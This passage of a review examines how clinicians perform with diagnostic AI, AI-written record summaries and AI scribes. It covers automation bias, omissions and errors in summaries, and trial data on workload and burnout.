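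The analysis was small and unplanned, and the 3% was one case out of 29, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Repetition also leaves less room for new suggestions. If three of the AI's five diagnoses repeated the clinician's, only two could be ones she had not thought of.

A second opinion that draws on the first also provides weaker confirmation. Suppose a clinician's leading diagnosis is right 75% of the time. An independent AI is right 85% of the time, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong diagnosis in one case out of five. Then

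both right = 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375

both wrong in the same way = 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.0075

so if they agree, the diagnosis is right about 99% of the time. Now suppose that the AI simply repeats the clinician's diagnosis in half of all cases and is independent in the rest. They agree more often, but the shared diagnosis is right only about 84% of the time. These numbers are invented, and repeating a diagnosis somewhere on a list is not the same as ranking it first. Still, a clinician who doesn't know that the AI has read her answer could take its agreement for much stronger evidence than it is. In both groups, over 95% of clinicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own lists of diagnoses.

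Software could fairly easily keep the AI's opinion independent of the clinician's by having the AI analyse the vignette in a separate session and combining the two opinions only afterwards. This would not stop the clinician from anchoring on the AI's opinion.

### Corrections and new errors in lung pathology

Vignette trials are too small to show much about rare harms. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each read 658 cases twice, once with an AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half started with the AI. The study produced 5,264 pairs of readings, each by one pathologist on one case.

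The pathologists had four tasks. The first was to determine from biopsies whether a cancer had started in the lung or spread there. Two tasks used surgical specimens, one to distinguish the two main types of lung cancer and the other to identify where a tumour had started. The fourth used frozen sections, which pathologists examine during an operation, from cases in which the original report had expressed doubt about whether the tissue was malignant. When the pathologists used the AI, they saw its predicted label as they viewed the digital slides.

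Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The AI alone was right in 97.7% of readings. The published counts make it possible to break down all 5,264 pairs:

| Reading without AI | AI's label | Reading with AI | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 4,327 |
| wrong | right | right | 473 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 324 |
| right | right | wrong | 20 |
| right | wrong | right | 22 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 12 |
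| wrong | wrong | right | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 |

In 477 pairs, the pathologist was wrong without the AI and right with it, while in 32 the pathologist went from right to wrong. In 12 of those 32, the pathologist adopted a wrong label from the AI. In the other 20, the pathologist chose a wrong answer even though the AI's label was right.

Those 20 show that people don't always read the same slide the same way twice. The "change" in each row is a difference between two separate readings, not a revision made after seeing the AI's advice. Some of the 477 corrections would therefore have happened without the AI. The overall gain of 8.5 points is more reliable than the breakdown because chance variation affects readings with and without the AI alike.

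With that caution, the table gives an approximate RAIR of 473 / (473 + 324) = 59% and an RSR of 22 / (22 + 12) = 65%. The RSR is no better than in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study. Wrong labels did little harm, mainly because there were few of them and most occurred in cases that the pathologists also found difficult. Without the AI, pathologists were right in 34 of the 120 readings (28%) in which its label was wrong, compared with 83% overall.

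Guo and colleagues report that pathologists adopted the wrong label in 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%). That rate may overstate automation bias, because in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 would count as over-reliance under Schemmer and colleagues' narrower definition.

A less accurate AI could introduce many more errors. If these pathologists had the same RAIR and RSR but worked with an AI that was 90% accurate and whose errors were independent of theirs, its advice would still correct about 90 errors per 1,000 readings, as the real one's did. But its wrong labels would cause about 29 new errors, up from about 2. All eight pathologists worked at the hospital that had supplied much of the training data. When the researchers tested the model on specimens from two other hospitals, it was noticeably worse at telling primary from metastatic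 tumours in surgical specimens. A hospital that buys such a program can't assume that the rate of harm will be as low there.

In the trial itself, pathologists made more errors by not using correct labels than by following wrong ones. In 324 readings, the AI was right and the pathologist was wrong both times, while a wrong label seems to have caused an error in 12.

The screen did not show how confident the AI was, which might have helped pathologists decide which labels to accept and which to check. When Guo and colleagues later sorted the cases by the model's confidence, all 120 wrong labels fell in the least confident group, which made up about a third of the cases. In the most confident group, the AI was always right, yet pathologists using it were right only 95.5% of the time. But the researchers drew the boundaries between groups after seeing the cases, so the AI would probably make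 a few confident mistakes on a new set.

Pathologists with less than five years of specialist experience gained 12.5 points, while the more experienced ones gained 4.4. Agreement among all the pathologists also rose, from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this increase is good, since they were also right more often. But a hospital that relies on a second pathologist to catch the first one's mistakes has less protection if both have seen the same label.

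The pathologists' median time per case also fell, from 95 to 76 seconds, and their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10. Confidence can rise even when clinicians are wrong. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a randomised trial that 76 physicians completed, those with the AI made more correct diagnoses than those who only searched the internet, but when they were wrong, they were more often highly confident. A physician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

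### How much of the AI's advantage clinicians gain

In each of these studies the AI alone scored higher than clinicians without it, so one can ask how much of that advantage clinicians picked up:

share of the gap closed = (clinicians with AI − clinicians without AI) / (AI alone − clinicians without AI)

A share of 0% means that the AI made no difference, and 100% means that clinicians did as well as the AI. Everett and colleagues give the AI's own score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, so the shares for their trial are ranges.

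| Study | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | about 12% |
| trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | about 71% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% to 90% | 45% to 57% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% to 90% | 66% to 83% |
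| Guo and colleagues | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% | about 59% |

(Where the researchers reported adjusted differences, the last column uses those.)

These shares are approximate because some of the scores measure reasoning and others measure accuracy, and because Goh and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4's own performance comes from only three runs through the vignettes. But outside that first trial, clinicians gained roughly half or more of the AI's advantage, and they did not score higher than the AI in any of the studies. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the remaining difference between the clinicians and the AI was not statistically significant.

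In a study of 227 radiologists, giving them an AI's output on chest X-rays did not improve their average accuracy, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them by a standard measure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports this in its summary of a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team attributed the result to *automation neglect*, meaning that radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

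Automation neglect and automation bias can occur in the same clinician. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists missed about 40% of the corrections the AI offered, and when the AI was wrong, they gave up about a third of their own correct answers. Telling them to trust the AI more would reduce neglect but worsen bias, and telling them to be sceptical would do the opposite.

### Whether the combination beats both members

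*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues that pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians with AI did about 7 percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. But fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse.

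The second finding does not necessarily mean that clinicians use AI badly. If a clinician, an AI and the two together were equally good, and their scores differed only by chance, the team would come first in about a third of studies. The team may also fail to come first when clinicians use the AI well, because they may have almost nothing to add to it. In the lung pathology trial, choosing the right answer whenever either the pathologist or the AI had it would have given a score of 98.4%, only 0.7 percentage points above the AI alone.

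Small trials often can't show whether physicians with AI do better or worse than the AI alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, the two did not differ significantly, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so either could have been much better.

Some researchers think the experiments are too short to show what human–AI teams can achieve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, not limited to medicine, in which teams on average did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. It argues that this result arose because researchers paid too little attention to whether people could learn during the experiment. A clinician who finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong might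 learn when to overrule it, but feedback in ordinary practice is often slow or missing.

Liu and colleagues also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. This is at most weak evidence for Everett and colleagues' AI-first order, because clinicians can work alongside an AI without it going first. The finding also comes from comparing different studies, which probably differed in their tasks, programs and clinicians as well.

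The gain of 7 points is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to give its clinicians AI. The team's failure to beat the AI matters if the hospital is considering letting the AI decide alone. The AI's score of 92% is a poor guide to that decision because it comes from vignettes prepared by a physician, in which someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and written down the relevant findings.

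The 7-point gain may be too high. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes other meta-analyses from 2026 that found average gains when clinicians used language models. However, results varied, and there was a substantial risk of publication bias, in which studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also reported benefits, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. In a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, according to Hindustan Times.

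## Studies of AI-written record summaries and drafts

Clinicians on a ward start with the whole record, unlike participants in vignette trials, and some now use a language model to summarise it. Researchers have mostly measured how accurate the summaries are and how much time and effort they save. Very few have measured whether clinicians who read a summary still reach the right diagnosis.

### From record to summary

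A program that summarises records usually selects documents, searches them for relevant passages, writes the summary and adds citations. It can lose or distort a fact at each step.

Researchers at Stanford built a program called MedAgentBrief that drafted the *hospital course*, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay, overnight. Many of the details missing from its drafts were not available to the program. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), they concerned events after the draft, or laboratory and pathology data stored outside the clinical notes.

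When a record is long, the program also has to search it. Duke Health developed Scout, which plans each search and sends sub-programs to look through notes, laboratory values and other data. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. A breast surgery team in Boston used a program that converts the text of scanned records from other hospitals into numbers representing its meaning, so that it can find passages on a given topic. If the search misses a passage, it never reaches the language model, and the summary reads just as smoothly without it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) first checked the Boston program on 50 records. Its account of the mammogram was complete in 92% of cases, but its account of MRI scans in only 44%. These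 figures do not show whether the search missed the details or the language model left them out.

A language model can also change the meaning of a passage when it shortens it. The Boston program described a borderline lymph node as enlarged, and reported a patient's armpit as clear when no scan had covered it. In another study, GPT-4 correctly reported that a doctor had raised a patient's dose of diabetes medication, but wrote that the reason was worsening control of the diabetes. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show how well it was working.

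Citations let the reader click from a sentence to its source. They can make a wrong answer look supported, as in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, and they don't lead the reader to passages that the summary left out. Citations were also missing from four of the 62 summaries in the Boston pilot, and Park and colleagues noticed that these cases clustered around a system update.

### Why a missing fact is harder to catch

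In the invented case of the breathless man, checking each statement in the summary would not have revealed that the flight was missing. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from spoken consultations, points out that the reader has to notice what is absent. To do that, she must either know the missing fact already or read the record, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

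Gao and colleagues also had another language model split each of 70 Scout outputs into separate claims and check every claim against the patient's chart. It flagged 51 claims as wrong or invented. The researchers then reviewed five of the outputs by hand and found 187 claims, 17 of which the model had flagged. Four of the 17 were real errors, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and 11 had been flagged by mistake. This method can't reliably detect omissions, because it checks only the claims that appear in the output.

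Checking a summary for omissions requires a list of the facts it should contain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a method that scores summaries on whether they include those facts, though someone still has to decide which facts matter for each patient. MedAgentBrief, which drafts and checks a summary over several rounds, scored higher than a single instruction with every language model tested, but it cost more.

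Clinicians reported missing information more often than false information in three pilots, at Stanford, in Boston and at the New York health system NYU Langone. In the NYU Langone pilot, 22 clinicians saw AI summaries of earlier notes when they opened a patient's chart (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*). The Stanford figures come from TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

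| Pilot | Summaries with feedback | Missing information | Wrong or invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 100 | 25% had omissions | 20% had inaccuracies, 2% had invented content |
| Boston | 62 | 45% got a low rating for thoroughness | 16% got a low rating for accuracy |
| NYU Langone | 444 | 19.3% were too short or missed something important | 2.9% had inaccurate or invented content |

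The questions differed between pilots, so the rows can't be compared. Within each row, the true gap is probably wider than it looks, because clinicians could report only the omissions they noticed. The Stanford physicians were well placed to notice omissions because they were caring for the patients. A clinician seeing a patient for the first time is not well placed to notice them. Five of the 22 participants at NYU Langone said they sometimes skipped the full notes and relied on the summary.

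### The Scout trial

Gao and colleagues tested Scout with 20 physicians, nurses and other staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed 10 cases in random order, five with Scout and five with the electronic record alone. For each case, they used a real patient's chart to fill in a form, such as one to prepare a cancer patient's case for discussion by a team of specialists, or one to list what had changed since a kidney patient's last visit. For the Scout cases, the researchers asked participants to verify their work in either Scout or the record.

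| | Record alone | Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes | 37.6% less (31.1% to 43.5%) |
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 32.8 | 24.1 | −8.7 (−12.0 to −5.5) |
| Accuracy (0 to 10) | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness (0 to 10) | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance (0 to 10) | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

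The workload score left out physical demand. Effort fell by 18 points and mental demand by 17, while frustration hardly changed. Participants timed themselves and knew when they had Scout, so hopes for the new program could have influenced their workload ratings. The physicians who scored the forms did not know which ones came from Scout.

Participants rated their performance about 5 points worse with Scout, even though the forms were at least as good. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. In the lung pathology trial, by contrast, confidence rose with the AI. A little doubt may be useful here if it leads someone to open the chart.

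The researchers had asked participants to verify their work, but participants can't have checked everything closely. The five outputs the researchers examined by hand contained about 37 claims each. If those outputs were typical, participants would have had less than 10 seconds per claim even if they had spent the entire six minutes checking, and in that time they also had to type the request, wait for the answer and arrange the form. They probably checked the claims that looked doubtful or important and accepted the rest.

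The trial was designed to show that average quality did not fall by more than half a point. This is a sensible test of routine quality but a weak test for rare, serious mistakes. If Scout caused an error that cut the accuracy score from 8 to 3 in four of every 100 forms and left the other scores unchanged, the average would fall by 0.2 points, the lower end of the confidence interval. Ten such errors in every 100 forms would lower it by half a point, the limit the researchers had agreed to tolerate. If Scout also slightly improved the other forms, there could be more of these errors for the same fall in the average.

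One hundred forms are also too few to measure directly how often such mistakes occur. If Scout missed a vital fact in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance that the trial contained no example. To show reliably that an aid had raised the rate of serious omissions from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 forms in each group.

The scorers had chosen charts of patients they knew, so they could notice missing information more easily than most readers of a summary. But they judged completeness against the items on the form. If a form about heart disease has no question about recent travel, a summary that leaves out a long flight loses no points. Gao and colleagues call for a study of Scout's errors of omission and commission.

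### Discharge drafts at Stanford and NYU Langone

François Grolleau and colleagues published a pilot study of MedAgentBrief in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. For 10 weeks, the program emailed nightly drafts to 11 hospital physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. It wrote 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges, and the physicians put AI-written text into the final summary in 57% of cases. The 57% figure does not distinguish heavily edited drafts from unedited ones.

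Physicians rated 88 of the 100 drafts they assessed as having no potential for harm, even unedited. They thought one was likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators who reviewed it concluded that it posed no risk. They rated none as likely to cause severe harm or death. With only 100 drafts, the true rate of severe harm could still be about 3%, which would be 11 or 12 of the 384 discharges if physicians caught no errors.

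TechTarget quotes the study's conclusion that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that the omissions did not change immediate decisions. The first claim is almost true by definition, since physicians supplied the list of omissions. Some of the missing content also mattered for later diagnosis. The drafts did not always convey that the team had been unsure of the diagnosis or had considered others. The treating physician knows about those doubts, but the patient's family doctor may mistake a tentative diagnosis for a settled one, as in Greengrass's example of the handover summary.

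The average score for work exhaustion, a component of burnout, fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, which is below the usual cutoff of 1.33. But two of the 10 physicians who answered the survey got worse, and three reported a higher cognitive load. The study had no comparison group, so a quieter season or the researchers' attention could explain part of the improvement.

Time savings were small and not statistically significant. TechTarget reports an average saving of 2.9 minutes per summary, whereas epocrates reports that five of seven physicians saved up to 2.9 minutes. Yet about two-thirds of physicians thought the drafts saved them time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. Grolleau and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is cognitive offloading, because physicians found it less tiring to revise a text than to write one from scratch.

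This offloading could lead physicians to miss problems in a patient's care, an effect the pilot did not measure. A physician who writes the hospital course herself has to review the stay, and may notice a test result that nobody followed up or a symptom that the diagnosis doesn't explain. She has less reason to review the stay if she is revising a coherent draft.

In a study at NYU Langone, residents revised drafts of the hospital course for 100 admissions, some written by AI and others by physicians. They edited less of the AI drafts, but senior physicians who reviewed the revised texts found more errors in those that had started with AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The lighter editing could mean that the AI drafts were good, and the reviewers did rate them as more complete. Together with the extra errors, though, it suggests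 that residents missed mistakes because the text looked finished. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors to begin with, with residents catching the same share of them.

Human review can remove most errors from a draft. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in the sentence, so a proofreader can spot them without the patient's record. A language model's mistakes usually make sense, which makes them harder to spot without the record. For example, one of the NYU Langone note summaries stated that a patient who was taking a blood thinner was not taking one.

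### Outside records in breast surgery

The Boston team had a stronger reason to want summaries because many of its new patients arrive with scanned mammogram, biopsy and MRI reports from other hospitals. Physician assistants normally read these reports and write a history before the surgeon sees the patient. In September 2025, the team used the AI program to summarize the records of 62 such patients.

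Clinicians rated most of the summaries highly for accuracy and usefulness, but they noted errors in 25 of them (40%). In 13 (about one in five of all the summaries), the errors could have affected treatment. Some summaries put the cancer in the wrong breast or described abnormal cells as cancer. Others omitted findings in the opposite breast or didn't mention that the small metal clip marking the biopsy site had moved. A surgeon may use that clip to find the tumour.

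Clinicians did not clearly save time or effort. Scores for mental demand (9.3 and 11 out of 20) and time pressure (8.5 and 10.5) did not differ significantly between the surveys before and after the pilot. Fifteen people answered the first survey and only eight answered the second, so a real reduction could easily have gone unnoticed. In the comments, one clinician wrote that the program saved typing but that she had to re-review, reformat and correct the text, so preparing a chart took about as long as before. Another said she had never needed to proofread when she wrote her own histories.

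This verification burden fell on people who were checking conscientiously. Participants who used Scout saved more than a third of their time on similar work, perhaps because Scout was better or because its forms matched what they needed. They may also have checked less, but this can't be determined because neither study included planted errors to test how many participants would find.

Three of the six surgeons in the first survey said they read the physician assistant's history before looking at the chart themselves. If an AI summary shaped that history, the summary's omissions can carry over into it. Because the history has a colleague's name on it, the surgeon then has less reason to suspect these omissions than if she had read the AI summary directly.

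### GPT-4 and doctors on the same records

Errors in AI summaries matter less if doctors' summaries are just as bad. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had seven British general practitioners invent 70 patient records, each with 10 consultations. A different doctor and GPT-4 each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both versions with access to the full record.

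The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall than GPT-4's, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Accuracy was similar, and raters noted 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important, which seems to be partly because it left more in. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 92% of cases for the doctors' summaries and 41% for GPT-4's. Superfluous material makes it harder for the reader to find the important facts.

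The raters were the same seven doctors who had written the records and the human summaries, though none rated a record or summary of their own. About 90% of the time, they correctly guessed whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written a summary, so a preference for colleagues' work could have influenced the scores.

The records were much easier to summarize than those in Boston. Each was short enough to paste into GPT-4 whole, so no search could miss a passage, and none contained scanned pages or conflicting reports from different hospitals. The result therefore shows how well GPT-4 could condense a tidy text. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters scored physicians' notes higher than a language model's for completeness (4.16 against 4.00 out of 5), correctness (4.90 against 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

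However, the comparison probably makes the doctors look better than they would in practice. They took a median of seven minutes to read each record, and a standard appointment in British general practice lasts 10 minutes. In a real appointment, the alternative to an AI summary is often a quick look at the last few entries. At NYU Langone, some of the "errors" that clinicians reported were accurate facts that they had overlooked.

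### Drafted replies to patients

Language models also draft replies to patients' messages on hospital websites. A draft can contain medical advice, and a clinician may have only a minute to approve it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. Raters often judged the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies, but in real use clinicians adopted few of them and nearly always edited the ones they did. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a later study of a patient portal, which found that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can leave physicians with more editing.

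*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look at for no benefit.

Clinicians who use few AI drafts may still not be checking them carefully. For example, if 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous mistake and clinicians choose 194 drafts for tone or convenience, about 10 of the dangerous ones will be among them. How many reach patients then depends on how many of those 10 mistakes clinicians notice while editing. Researchers can't measure this from logs, because nobody has marked which drafts were wrong, but they could measure it in an experiment with planted errors.

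### Diagnosis after reading a summary

A trial of AI summaries at the University of California, Los Angeles, has a planned enrollment of 284 outpatient physicians, far more than any of the summary pilots. According to UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, half get an AI summary tool within the electronic record for 90 days and half work as usual. The primary outcome is task load, measured with a questionnaire adapted from the NASA-TLX. The registry entry lists the trial as in progress and gives no results.

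The trial should give a far more precise estimate of the effect on workload than the pilots did. Its other planned outcomes include time spent in the record, professional fulfilment, ease of use and patients' experience. None of them measures missed facts or wrong diagnoses, so the trial can't show whether a lower task load came with lower accuracy.

None of the summary studies described here compared the diagnoses clinicians made from an AI summary with those they made from the record. The Scout trial came closest. Participants had to give a more specific version of the recorded diagnosis on its emergency medicine form, and to judge whether a patient's depression met the criteria for treatment resistance on its psychiatry form. But the scorers graded each form as a whole, and only six of the 20 participants worked on these two forms. Shemtob and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know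 how their summaries would affect care, and Silberlust and colleagues call for research on how summaries influence diagnostic reasoning.

A suitable experiment would not have to be very large. Researchers could take records in which one note changes the diagnosis, like the phone call about the flight and the sore calf in the invented case of the breathless man. One group of physicians would get only the record, a second would also get a summary that mentions the call, and a third would get a summary that omits it. All would have the same limited time and could open any note. The first group is needed because physicians in a hurry may miss the call even without a summary. If 60% of that group diagnosed correctly and 40% did so with the incomplete summary, about 95 diagnoses per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if each physician diagnosed several patients.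 Researchers could also log which notes the physicians opened, to see whether those who missed the clot had stopped looking or had read the note without acting on it.

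## Measurements of clinicians' mental workload

The UCLA trial of record summaries has not yet reported results, and most existing workload data concern a different product, the *AI scribe*, which drafts visit notes from recorded consultations. Of the 21 studies in the August 2026 review by Gong and colleagues, 13 tested scribes. Only three tested AI for medical images, and three tested decision support such as alerts. Of the other two, one tested a program that drafts replies to patients' messages, and one tested an app meant to relieve nurses' burnout.

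The studies covered 2,885 health professionals in seven countries, but this total overstates the strength of the evidence. One study of scribes supplied 1,430 of them, and its before-and-after burnout result includes only the 265 who completed both surveys. Clinicians who had stopped using the scribe may have been less likely to answer the second survey.

### Pooled results for scribes

Gong and colleagues pooled six outcomes, each from two or three studies.

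| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 2 | −1.46 | −2.81 to −0.11 |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 | −2.16 to −0.42 |
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 | −3.64 to 1.07 |
| Time spent on notes | 2 | −0.24 | −1.10 to 0.61 |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points | −0.58 to −0.12 |
| Burnout | 3 | odds ratio 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 |

(The first four effects are in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is already a large effect.)

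Mental demand fell as much as effort did, but only the fall in effort was statistically significant. The two studies' results were very similar for effort but less so for mental demand. Gong and colleagues also used a cautious method that, with only two studies, multiplies the standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. Two studies provide very little information about how much results vary between hospitals, and a third could change the average a lot. The usual method would therefore have made the fall in mental demand look more certain than it was, with an interval of −1.65 to −0.93.

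A hospital about to buy a scribe needs to know what might happen there, so the *prediction interval*, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, is more useful to it than the confidence interval, which describes the average effect across settings. For burnout, the prediction interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.06 to 3.82. If half of a hospital's clinicians are burned out, the pooled odds ratio of 0.47 would lower that share to about 32%, but the prediction interval is compatible with anything from 6% to 79%. The prediction interval for work exhaustion (−1.03 to 0.33) also includes no effect.

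The prediction intervals are wide almost entirely because there were only three studies of each outcome, although those studies agreed well. The width does not mean that scribes made burnout worse anywhere. More studies with similar results would narrow the intervals quickly.

The choice of studies is a bigger concern. The three NASA-TLX results all come from two studies without control groups, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* and *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, which compared clinicians before and after they got a scribe. For the second study, the Californian health system Sutter Health specifically selected the 100 participants, who included clinical leaders and medical software enthusiasts. Sutter was also an investor in the company that made the scribe, according to Gong and colleagues.

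In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, a drop of about a quarter. These percentages correspond to 41% lower odds of burnout, but the study reports 74% lower odds after adjusting for differences between clinicians and organisations. Some of the drop might have happened without the scribes, since people are more likely to volunteer for such a pilot when their paperwork is at its worst.

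Only the work exhaustion result includes randomised trials, but one of its three studies tested GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' messages rather than scribes. In that study, task load fell by about 14 points on a 100-point scale in five weeks, although clinicians used only about 20% of the drafts.

### Two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties at UCLA to one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Its preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports that the researchers recruited physicians through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders, so the participants were probably more enthusiastic about scribes than most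 physicians.

| Compared with usual care | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Time writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4% to 5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to 0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to 0.01) |

(The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.)

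The time savings were small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that users of Nabla, an AI scribe, cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group cut theirs by 18 seconds. If the extra 23 seconds came entirely from visits where physicians used Nabla, it saved roughly 78 seconds in each of those visits. Human scribes may save more time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two emergency departments where human scribes reduced documentation time by 36%.

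The task load scale in this trial runs to 400. On a 100-point scale, the reductions are about 10 points for DAX and 8 for Nabla, which is close to the 10-point threshold that Gong and colleagues use for a difference that matters. They describe reductions of 24 to 40 points with scribes, but the upper figure seems to be the DAX result without the conversion.

DAX users reported less task load even though they saved almost no time. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a note, as the Stanford physicians found with discharge summaries. But physicians in the DAX study knew which group they were in, and those who had hoped for a scribe but didn't get one may have rated their work more harshly. A later comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians also found only modest time savings. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the investigators, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI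 scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that these savings are unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of the scribe Abridge at UW Health in Wisconsin. The 66 participants were 48 physicians and 18 physician assistants and nurse practitioners. All of them eventually got the scribe, but the researchers randomly chose who started in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026). Those still waiting served as the comparison group. This design helps separate the scribe's effect from changes that affected everyone, such as a quieter season.

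Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). The share of participants with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). The researchers did not count this rise as significant, although the interval just excludes zero, because the trial had two main outcomes and they had set a stricter threshold for each.

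Participants spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on notes, and removing extreme values barely changed this result. After-hours work fell by 30 minutes a day in the initial analysis, but when the researchers excluded the highest 3% of observations, the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer significant.

The effect on exhaustion was somewhat larger than at UCLA, perhaps because clinicians used the scribe more. Median use was 71% of notes, compared with about a third of visits at UCLA. Participants had to be willing to use the scribe and complete training, so the benefit may be smaller in a hospital that gives it to everyone.

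Neither trial was designed to test whether clinicians caught the scribe's mistakes. At UCLA, physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. These reports cover only the errors that someone noticed. In Wisconsin, the researchers assessed 7,966 notes, apparently using a language model. The notes averaged 4.99 out of 5 for comprehensibility, 4.44 for accuracy and 3.97 for synthesis of the information. A clinician therefore can't judge a note's accuracy by how well it reads.

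### More work with images and alerts

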